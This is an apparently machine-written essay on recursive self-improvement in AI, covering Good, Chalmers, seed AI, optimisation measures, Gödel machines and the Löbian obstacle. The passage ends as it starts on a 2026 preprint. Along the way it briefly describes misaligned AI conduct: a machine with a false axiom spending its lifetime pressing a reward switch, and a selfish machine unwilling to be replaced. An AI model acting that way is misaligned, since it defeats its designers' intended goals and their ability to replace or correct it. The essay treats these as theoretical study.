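# Can recursive self-improvement in AI be reasoned about without assuming it resembles human cognition?

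## What recursive self-improvement is, and where the human mind enters the argument

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to AI systems increase the capacity to make further improvements. An AI system helps to build a better one, which helps to build the next, and the process continues as long as each round leaves the builders, human or artificial, better equipped than before. If this happened quickly enough, it would produce an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability. Writers disagree about how fast the rise would be. According to the entry on the subject at the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a fast, abrupt and local jump, while the economist Robin Hanson expects a slow accumulation of improvements without a sharp change.

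The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism of an intelligence explosion in 1959, as Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Neither man had a working system to study, so they reasoned from human designers, the only ones they knew, and much of the later literature did the same. Engineers now make AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until a program predicts text or solves problems well, and the result may not think, want or learn as a person does. If forecasts of recursive self-improvement depend on that resemblance, they are open to doubt too.

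### Good's argument, step by step

Most later authors start from the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up three sentences, which come apart into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
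4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Step 1 is only a definition, but much of the argument depends on it. It compares the machine with "any man" and covers every intellectual activity, including designing machines. A machine that beat all human chess players and translators but could not lay out a circuit would not qualify. Good therefore had to suppose a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, but he did not have to show separately that it would be good at design.

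The move from step 3 to step 4 is less secure. Chalmers (2010) gives the reasoning for it in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed it, it is one of the machines that people can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs. Chalmers writes that a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of".

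That proviso separates having a capacity from using it. Chalmers calls whatever might stop an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems a "defeater", and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He also grants that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. An explosion also needs some condition on the size of the gains as well as a supply of them, because a sequence can rise forever and still level off, as it would if each gain were half the size of the one before.

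### One program, or a whole development process

Good's machine designs other machines, while the system described in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) works on its own design. Yudkowsky calls it a seed AI, "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The popular version appears in *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a community website where much of this discussion took place. In that version, the program repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, starting from minimal intelligence and ending beyond the human level.

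Yudkowsky's account gives people a larger role. He warns that nobody can rely on an unintelligent program to bootstrap itself, and he describes how the division of labour between the AI and its programmers changes in stages. At first the AI can do no more than an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what it does. Later it improves a few of its own components, but the programmers still account for nearly all the progress. Later still, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Only after that could progress continue without programmers.

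Yudkowsky also distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement, by separating the improver from the stock of things it improves. His example of weak self-improvement is human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so the stock grows faster and faster, but the brains doing the work have stayed essentially the same for about fifty thousand years. In strong self-improvement, changes in the stock make the improver itself more intelligent. He holds that this has no analogue in any known natural process.

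In 2026, "recursive self-improvement" often refers to more than a single program improving itself. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, applies the phrase to companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that are racing to automate AI research. In this usage, the system that improves is a development process made up of staff, models, computers and data. The process produces a new model, which then joins in the work. No program has to edit itself while it runs. A neural network's abilities lie mostly in numbers set by training, which a programmer cannot rewrite line by line, and developers usually get a better network by training another one. The Alignment Forum's entry counts neural networks among the designs that would have a harder time improving themselves. That may be true of a program that edits its own code, but it has little bearing on a company that trains successors.

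Yudkowsky's distinction applies to the wider case as a matter of degree. A company whose human researchers do all the improving, and which only sells its models, improves itself in the weak sense. As models take over part of the research, the improver begins to change along with the product.

### One turn of the improvement loop

Suppose a company gives a language model the code it uses to train new models and asks for a faster version. The model suggests reordering some of the calculations, which should cut a ten-day training run to nine days. The company tests this by training one small model with the old code and one with the new, then comparing how long the runs take and how many errors the models make. The new code is faster and the model it produces is no less accurate, so the company uses it to train its next model, then asks that model to make the code faster again.

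One turn of the improvement loop consists of proposing a change, building it, testing it, and using the result in the next turn. The evaluator is the part of the loop that tests the change and determines whether it counts as an improvement. It can be a benchmark, a proof checker, or a person. The generation time is how long one turn takes.

One turn can help the next in two ways. Faster training lets the company run more experiments on the same computers. And if the company spends the saved day on further training, the next model may be better at finding changes. Without either effect, the company has a faster routine but no recursive improvement. The loop can also go wrong at the evaluator. If a routine does well on small models but badly on large ones, the company records a mistake as progress and carries it into every later turn.

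None of this depends on how the model reached its proposal. It may have worked through the problem as an engineer would, or it may have produced ten thousand variants and kept the one that ran. But the description covers only one turn of the loop, and forecasting a hundred requires some idea of how many improvements remain to be found, how good the next model will be at finding them, and what will keep the loop going. Writers have used human beings as a guide to these questions in four ways.

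### Four roles for the human mind

Some writers use the human mind as a model of the mechanism, assuming that the machine works as a brain does or will have to. Good expected this of the first ultraintelligent machine, and thought its designers would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". Chalmers argues similarly that human-level AI will arrive. The brain is a machine, engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be an AI. Prinz (2013), a critic, treats this as the basis of Chalmers's first premise, though Chalmers offers it as one argument among others. A sceptic can also use the mind as a model, and may say that a program which does not understand things as people do will never invent anything. A related worry is that a copy of the brain might behave correctly and still have no mind. Chalmers answers by stipulating that intelligence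 is to be measured by outputs alone, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Arguments about self-improvement can also model the machine's motives on human ones. In Good's earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), people educate a machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with something much better, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Both the worry and, in a way, the remedy are drawn from human careers. But Good also observes in the essay that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, whether or not they feel anything. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) relies even less on human psychology. He argues that goal-seeking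 systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He assumes that the systems pursue goals, but not that they have pride or ambition. Whether recursive self-improvement requires the pursuit of goals at all is a separate question.

Authors use the human mind as a yardstick for machine intelligence. Chalmers defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from "human-level AI" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky objects to that starting point. A compiler applies far more effort to low-level code than any person could, but a person may still outdo it on one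 short stretch where speed is critical. He sees no reason to expect machines to have a human balance of abilities, or to expect progress to pause at the human level, which is merely where evolution first produced a species able to study the subject. If he is right, an improving system need not pass through a "human-level" stage.

The last role is that of data source, where records of human work supply the rates. An article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, which Chalmers quotes, contains a very pure example: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Once machines of human ability do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

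2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which speed has passed every finite level. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that the laws of physics would cut it short. The figure of two years describes an industry staffed by human engineers. The article predicted a singularity by 2021, according to Chalmers, who distrusts hardware trends as a guide because he thinks software the greater obstacle. Yudkowsky had by then marked the article obsolete.

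### Dropping one role leaves the others in place

A forecaster can believe that AI systems think nothing like people and still estimate the speed of progress from the output of human laboratories. These positions are consistent because the estimate concerns how hard improvements are to find, not what happens inside the machine. That difficulty may depend on the problem rather than on who is working on it, but the forecaster needs to give a reason for thinking so.

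The writers above differ in which of these roles they give the human mind. Good modelled the first machine on the brain but asked of the later ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He measured machines against human intelligence throughout. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, dismissed the idea that AI systems would develop "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status", but still expected an intelligence explosion. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky takes much of his account of intelligence from human psychology and evolution. But he declines to infer the speed of strong self-improvement from the growth of human culture, because the intelligence doing the improving stayed constant while culture grew. He thinks the exponential growth of culture sets neither a lower bound for the early stages of a seed AI nor an upper bound for the later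 ones.

Some of these roles tend to occur together. Anyone who takes a rate from human research has to say how much human research a machine's work is worth, and that conversion uses the human yardstick again. The 1996 argument needs both, since its timeline starts when machines reach "human equivalence" and it measures their labour in subjective years. Motive is easier to separate, because a company can run the self-improvement loop for its own reasons with models that have no wishes about it.

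### What would count as a yes

We can ask whether the loop runs at all, how fast it runs, and how far it goes before something stops it. The answer to the title question is yes if a conclusion about at least one of these still stands after we remove each of the four roles. We remove a role by striking out every premise that uses the human mind in that way, then checking whether the conclusion follows from what remains, or from a substitute premise that doesn't mention a mind. The conclusion has to hold whether or not the machines resemble people, so nobody has to deny the resemblance.

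The test does not cover two things. An argument can include people as part of the world, such as the staff who approve experiments or the customers who pay for them, without using them as a model of the machine. And if a researcher measures a similarity between a language model and a human thinker, that similarity is a finding rather than an assumption, and an argument can use it as evidence like any other finding.

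The speed explosion shows how strict the test has to be. Without the human record, the argument loses its two-year and four-year figures and its support for the idea that every doubling takes the same amount of work. It keeps only the conditional that if each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time. Because this is arithmetic, it is true of any machine and gives no reason to expect anything to happen. Answering yes to this report's question would also require evidence that the condition holds, and that evidence could not depend on assuming that the machines resemble people.

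## Definitions of optimisation and capability that mention no mind

Good and Chalmers both argue about intelligence, and both compare machine intelligence with human intelligence. A forecaster who wants to avoid that comparison needs another quantity that can grow from one round of self-improvement to the next. Some candidates measure optimisation, while others measure general ability or only the ability to build better systems. An optimisation process is anything that reliably moves a system into a small, specified set of outcomes, whether or not it has a mind. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, and *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page by the research group Dovetail, lists finding one among the group's core problems.

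### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, scores a result by how seldom chance would match it. The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, divide by the total, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

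Suppose the language model that looks for faster training code can choose among 2²⁰ designs, about a million, and the company ranks them by running time. The model finds a design that only three others match or beat. Four designs, including that one, are at least as good. They make up 4 ÷ 2²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁸ of the total, so the score is 18 bits. A design drawn at random would do as well about once in 262,000 draws, and each further bit halves that chance.

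The calculation doesn't depend on how the model found the design. Yudkowsky calls the ranking a "preference ordering", which suggests a wish, but here it is a table of running times. If nobody has supplied the ranking, an observer has to infer it, which is difficult because any string of thirty coin tosses might be exactly what some mind wanted. Yudkowsky therefore says that an observer should assume an optimiser only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. If a coin always lands heads, it is simpler to say so than to say that the coin wants heads.

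Yudkowsky also explains why this score differs from human judgements of cleverness. Optimisation power is measured from random choice, but people start counting from their own level, so they give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find them. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason why people say that AI has made no progress.

The score can rise when nothing has improved. If another 2²⁰ useless designs are added to the list, the same discovery becomes one of the best 4 in 2²¹, and its score rises from 18 bits to 19. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure in a way that can prevent this. It replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the system had not acted. If nobody would have tried the useless designs, they have almost no default probability and the score stays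 at 18 bits.

Someone then has to supply the default probabilities. A commenter on the 2023 article argues that this is nearly the whole problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and you have to know that already to set the probabilities. Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky always meant the score to be relative to a prior, so that it measures how surprised an observer would be by the result if they believed no optimiser was at work. This reading is coherent, but it allows two observers with different beliefs to give the same result different scores.

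Comparisons within one fixed list are safer. If a second search finds a design that ranks in the top 64, it scores 14 bits, 4 fewer than the first search. Adding the useless designs raises both scores by one bit, so the gap stays at 4. But anyone who compares scores still has to decide what counts as a separate design, because the gap depends on it. Suppose the list gives each of the top four designs in sixteen versions that differ only in variable names. The first search's design is now one of 64 that are at least as good, the second's is one of 124, and the gap shrinks to just under one bit.

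The score also leaves out effort. A program that finds the single best design by testing every one scores 20 bits, so it ranks above a program that reaches 18 bits after a hundred tests. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised this objection. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which depends on the effort a search takes and the range of problems as well as on bits.

Bits also don't measure the size of a gain. An 18-bit design may save a day or a tenth of a second, and the next round of self-improvement depends on which. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to give large gains more weight by measuring every outcome against the worst one. This fails because adding a disastrous outcome that has no chance of happening can push the score arbitrarily close to zero. How quickly capability seems to grow also depends on the scale used to measure it, which matters for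 growth models.

### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour over time. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so even when disturbed along the way.

His first example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while it is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. A ball in a valley also qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a push. Moving billiard balls do not qualify, because a small nudge changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not qualify either, because a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

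A tree also qualifies as an optimising system, because it keeps growing after someone cuts off a branch, though no separate part of it optimises the rest. Flint thinks people expect to find a central mind with intentions because they believe they have one themselves. He also describes a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the crew rebuilds them.

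An AI company resembles the crew. If it loses a week's code, its staff and models rewrite it, and the process can continue towards a faster training routine even if no single model pursues a goal. On this definition, the loop needs no human-like motive inside the machine. Flint also considers how easily a system can be redirected. Altering a few of a robot's memory cells can make it put a vase in a different place, and changing the evaluator could redirect a company in much the same way.

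One difficulty is that the definition is very broad. It includes a metal bar that is hot at one end and settles to an even temperature, and a program that keeps setting a number to zero and so returns to zero after any interference. Allowing the number more digits makes the basin larger without making the task harder. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and accepts the rolling ball as a weak case. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance. This works for the ball, but the degree still depends on which configurations and disturbances the observer includes.

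Recursive self-improvement fits Flint's definition of optimisation awkwardly, because there may be no final design for the process to settle on. Flint discusses a similar case, a person trying to make money, and describes a continuous gradient instead of a fixed target because a bank balance has no upper limit. With that adjustment, an observer could use his definition to judge whether an improvement loop is running and what would divert it, but not how fast it improves.

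### Universal intelligence

Speeding up a training routine is one task, whereas Good's machine had to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a single score for general ability. It informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a more capable agent will notice and change its guess. The agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons, because the definition sets no conditions on what happens inside it.

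The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of play, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence
- μ is an environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1
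- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 12 bits has a weight of 1/4,096. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other gains four times as much as an agent with the opposite results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. It ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. The top score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes every computable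 environment into account and that no computer could run. Nobody can exactly calculate K, the length of an environment's shortest description, so any practical test has to approximate the score.

Legg and Hutter cannot weight infinitely many environments equally, so they give simpler ones more weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They support this choice partly with human intelligence tests, where the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. This argument relies on a human standard of good reasoning, but they also cite mathematical results about prediction that do not depend on it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

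#### The choice of reference machine

Simplicity also depends on the computer that runs the descriptions. Legg and Hutter play this down because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translating program, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. A hundred extra bits may matter little in a long description, but the formula puts description length in an exponent, where they can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

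Someone could build a reference machine on which a single bit describes the game of chess. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and all other environments together could have at most the other half. Deep Blue would then score higher than the program with the table, though neither program had changed.

Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained. Leike and Hutter (2015) are more critical in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, although Hutter helped write the original definition. They call this kind of intelligence "entirely subjective" and describe choices of reference machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

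*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that requiring a natural machine, for instance one that another machine can simulate with a short program, only moves the choice to the other machine. Researchers can still agree on a simple machine beforehand and score every agent with it. The ranking will depend on that machine, but the machine need not resemble a brain.

The definition also doesn't easily cover a program that edits itself. Legg and Hutter separate the agent from its environment, with only signals passing between them, but such a program's own code is part of the world it acts on. An agent that merely learns still fits the definition, because a single rule can describe how its behaviour changes with experience. Flint credits Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski with showing how hard it is to design agents that improve their own reasoning when starting from this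 separation. A company that trains successor models avoids much of the problem, since it can score each model as a separate agent.

### Why no optimiser is best at every problem

There are mathematical limits to what any general measure can show. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all methods of searching a finite set for good candidates perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided they never test the same candidate twice.

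A small case shows why. Four designs each either work or fail, which makes 16 possible problems, and a method may test two of the designs. Whichever two it picks, even if the second choice depends on the first result, both tests fail in exactly 4 of the 16 problems. Every method therefore finds a working design in exactly 12 of them.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out general self-improvement. Gains on some problems bring equal losses on others only when performance is averaged over every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern to exploit. When problems share a pattern, one search method can do better on average than another. Suppose designs A and B share a part that determines whether they work, and C and D share a different one. There are then four possible problems, in which both pairs work, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Testing A and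 then B finds a working design in two of the four problems, while testing A and then C finds a working design in three.

Yudkowsky makes the same point when he associates the no-free-lunch theorems with a maximally disordered universe. A company that tests new training code on a small model relies on structure of this kind, because it expects large models to respond similarly. If they do, one method of finding improvements can be better than another throughout the company's work.

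The reply means accepting that one optimiser is better than another only for some set of problems, or some weighting of them, so a measure of general ability has to include that choice. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. When Hibbard adapted their measure to finite machines, he proved a no-free-lunch result for it and took this as a reason to look for a less abstract measure. The dependence on a choice of problems matters fairly little for the improvement loop, because AI development is a limited set of tasks, and a system can get steadily better at them without getting better at arbitrary puzzles. By the same reasoning, progress in AI development doesn't guarantee progress in medicine or any other field.

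### Skill for a given amount of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by building the solution into the program. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over an explicitly chosen scope of tasks. In simplified form, a system scores higher on a task the further it has to generalise beyond what it has encountered, and lower the more it relied on prior knowledge and experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a game equally well, one from ten rounds and the other from ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

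This definition does not mention people, but Chollet deliberately refers to them when he applies it. He regards human intelligence as general only within the range of tasks that people deal with, and he thinks a useful test should share that range. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles on knowledge that psychologists attribute to people from early life: that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and the basics of number and geometry. He wanted people and machines to start from similar knowledge to make the comparison fair.

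The human standard is therefore part of the test and can be separated from the definition. A researcher could replace the coloured grids with tasks from AI development and count whatever knowledge a machine starts with. That would remove the human content, but learning efficiency may still be the wrong quantity for predicting recursive self-improvement. A company with plenty of data and computers might use an inefficient learner to find a better training method, which would still improve the next model. The inefficiency would matter once data, money or time ran short.

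### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers, in his 2010 paper, asks whether the explosion argument needs the concept of intelligence at all. He notes that intelligence may not be a single thing, and that a concept which works for people may not extend to machines. He then restates the argument with two capacities, G and H, which only have to be comparable between systems. The new version has three premises:

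1. G amplifies itself, so that an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. H is a capacity that people care about, and large enough increases in G always produce certain small increases in H.

If these hold and no defeater intervenes, G explodes and H rises with it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G and a specific kind of reasoning as an example of H. He doesn't require the programmer to think as people do or to be good at everything.

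The second premise still compares the machine with people because they build the first system. If a company's staff and models build it together, the starting point is their joint capacity. The premise is then that this process can produce a system with more G than the process has. This counts people as part of the world rather than using them as a general standard of intelligence.

The other two premises need evidence. "Proportionate" has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen a scale for G, and a system may improve at programming without improving as much at building better programmers. The link between G and H is also uncertain. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but Chalmers recognises that such correlations may not carry over to machines. Assuming that they do means relying on evidence from humans. He also notes that many of the capacities people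 care about are not self-amplifying, so they will explode only to the extent that they correlate with one that is.

### Choosing the outcomes that count

These definitions make very different optimisers comparable, and the scores do not depend on whether an optimiser understood what it was doing. If an engineer, an exhaustive search program and a process of random mutation and selection each pick from the same list of 2²⁰ designs, the same calculation gives each a score in bits. In principle, it would also apply to biological evolution, if anyone could list the possible organisms and justify a ranking.

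People still have to choose what these definitions measure and how to rank it. Yudkowsky's definition requires an ordering and a measure of the possible outcomes, Flint's a target set, Legg and Hutter's a reference machine, Chollet's a scope of tasks, and Chalmers's a capacity worth caring about. Making these choices doesn't by itself assume that machines resemble people. A company may care about training time for entirely human reasons, but the number of hours is the same whatever kind of system wrote the code. If the company instead ranked designs by how clever its engineers found them, the measure would depend on human judgement.

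A measure can avoid comparisons with humans and still be a bad guide to recursive self-improvement. For example, a company might score its models only on changes that a computer can check within minutes. The score could rise for years while the models got no better at deciding which long experiments to run. If those decisions determined the pace of AI development, self-improvement would hardly speed up.

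## Proofs and arguments about programs that rewrite themselves

A program could try to prove that a change to itself will help before making it, whereas a company can test a change to its training code by running the new code. Logicians and computer scientists have studied the use of proof closely because they can state every assumption involved. Their results hold for any program that meets those assumptions, whether or not it resembles a person. Other writers ask why a program would change itself, and their answers depend on assumptions about motives.

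### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that chooses the rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine works like this:

1. The initial program has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world and may be any existing learning method, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for better programs.
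2. The program contains axioms, which are formal statements that the searcher may take as true. They describe what each hardware instruction does, the text of the initial program, the cost of computing, the rules of probability, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. A program can contain a description of itself without circularity, just as it can print its own text.
3. A further axiom defines the utility function, the number that the designer wants the machine to maximise. In the standard version, this is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
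4. The proof searcher tries out short programs, each of which proposes a rewrite and builds a proof line by line. They can add only an axiom or a line that follows from earlier lines by a listed rule, so they cannot produce an invalid proof.
5. The searcher succeeds when it proves that utility (switch now) > utility (keep running the present program).
6. The machine then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

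The comparison in step 5 is harder for a rewrite to pass because the present program would keep searching for better ones. Suppose one rewrite would bring the machine's expected lifetime reward to 105, while another hour of searching would find one that brings it to 120 even after the delay. Keeping the present program is then worth 120, so if the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is better, and it goes on searching. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. Whenever the machine makes a rewrite, starting it at once is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The comparison includes the effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof for each further level of self-improvement.

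"Optimal" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never prove to be better. Schmidhuber requires only that the axioms be consistent, which is too weak, because consistent axioms can be false. If an axiom wrongly describes a switch as a source of reward, the machine may prove that it should spend its lifetime pressing the switch.

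A useful rewrite need not make the machine more capable. Whether it does depends on the machine's utility function and environment. Schmidhuber describes a task in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In another example, a machine that will run for a hundred years proves that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

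### Why nobody has fully built one

One reason is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher can divide its time so that each extra binary symbol in a proof-building program halves that program's share. A program 100 symbols long gets about one part in 2¹⁰⁰. On a computer that performs a thousand trillion steps a second, the search would take about 40 million years for every step the successful program needs. Schmidhuber proves that this multiplier stays constant as problems get harder. The machine could reduce the multiplier by rewriting its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was useful. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems a builder should supply at the start, so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

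Another difficulty is the lack of suitable axioms. A company might be able to prove that reordering calculations gives the same result in fewer steps, but it has no axioms from which to prove that training a model for an extra day will make it better at finding changes. Schmidhuber's machine can record observations as theorems and so use experimental results in its proofs, but it still needs an axiom that connects an experiment on a small model to the behaviour of a large one.

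Gödel also proved that any consistent axioms rich enough for arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable. Even a machine with unlimited time might therefore miss useful rewrites. Schmidhuber plays this down, arguing that people could do little about such rewrites either. But engineers often adopt changes they have tested but cannot prove useful, and the builders of self-improving programs now do the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, replaces proof with testing.

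### The Löbian obstacle

If a machine rewrites itself and keeps a proof searcher, it has to judge a successor that will act on proofs of its own. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study programs that approve the construction of very similar successors, which then approve similar successors, like repeating tiles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the most direct way of writing such a program.

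Take a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "proves" and → means "implies". In words, if T can prove that a statement is true whenever T proves it, then T can already prove the statement.

If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it could prove the special case □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

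Suppose a program, the parent, takes an action only when T proves the action safe. One action it evaluates is building a faster successor that uses T in the same way.

1. The parent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. The parent cannot work out in advance which actions the successor will take.
3. It therefore needs to prove, for every b open to the successor, that □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
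4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given b only if T already proves that b is safe. The parent would need such a proof for every possible action, including any that are unsafe.

The parent cannot exclude the unsafe actions by proving that T will never approve them. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that T fails to prove something would show that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The parent therefore has to reject the successor, even though both follow the same rule and the successor might never make a mistake.

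The parent could check a finished proof that a particular action is safe, so the obstacle arises only when it has to approve the successor's actions in advance. *New report* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute announcement summarising a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, gives the reason for step 2. A program that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle.

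The Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new program has not yet found. Schmidhuber can assume that the axioms are consistent, but the machine cannot prove their consistency from those axioms. It may still be able to prove the value of simpler rewrites, such as replacing a subroutine with one that gives the same outputs in half the time.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

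The parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because the parent's own system, T, can prove some weaker systems reliable. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one. If the designer starts with ten layers of trust, the line of successors ends after ten handovers. Parametric polymorphism instead leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified, so that parent and successor can use the same written rules.

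Careless ways of restoring trust cause the opposite failure, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a program has to repair a fault but can do it on any day. On Monday it reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the fault will be repaired. It trusts such proofs, so it leaves the job to the successor. On Tuesday the successor reasons in the same way, and the fault is never repaired. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, two methods, parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, avoid both failures. The essay doesn't present either as final, and one remaining concern is whether a program can trust itself for the same sort of reasons that it would trust any other reliable part of the world.

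In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance what to do after each possible observation.

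A designer can also require each change to come with its own proof. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that this would let us prove properties of a self-modifying system, and that progress in verification and language models is a reason to revisit the idea. If a fixed checker examines the proofs, a language model can propose changes and no one has to trust its reasoning. The drawback is that the program cannot freely rewrite its checker.

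The Löbian obstacle therefore limits programs that demand a certain kind of guarantee, not self-improvement in general. MIRI itself writes in its summary that real-world agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. A company that accepts a successor because it did well in tests avoids the obstacle, but has no proof that later successors will be safe or useful.

### The "introspection threshold"

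*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, applies this kind of mathematics to language models. It starts from an idea that the mathematician John von Neumann developed in the late 1940s. He thought machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. He designed a self-reproducing machine that contained a description of itself, which it copied and passed on to its offspring.

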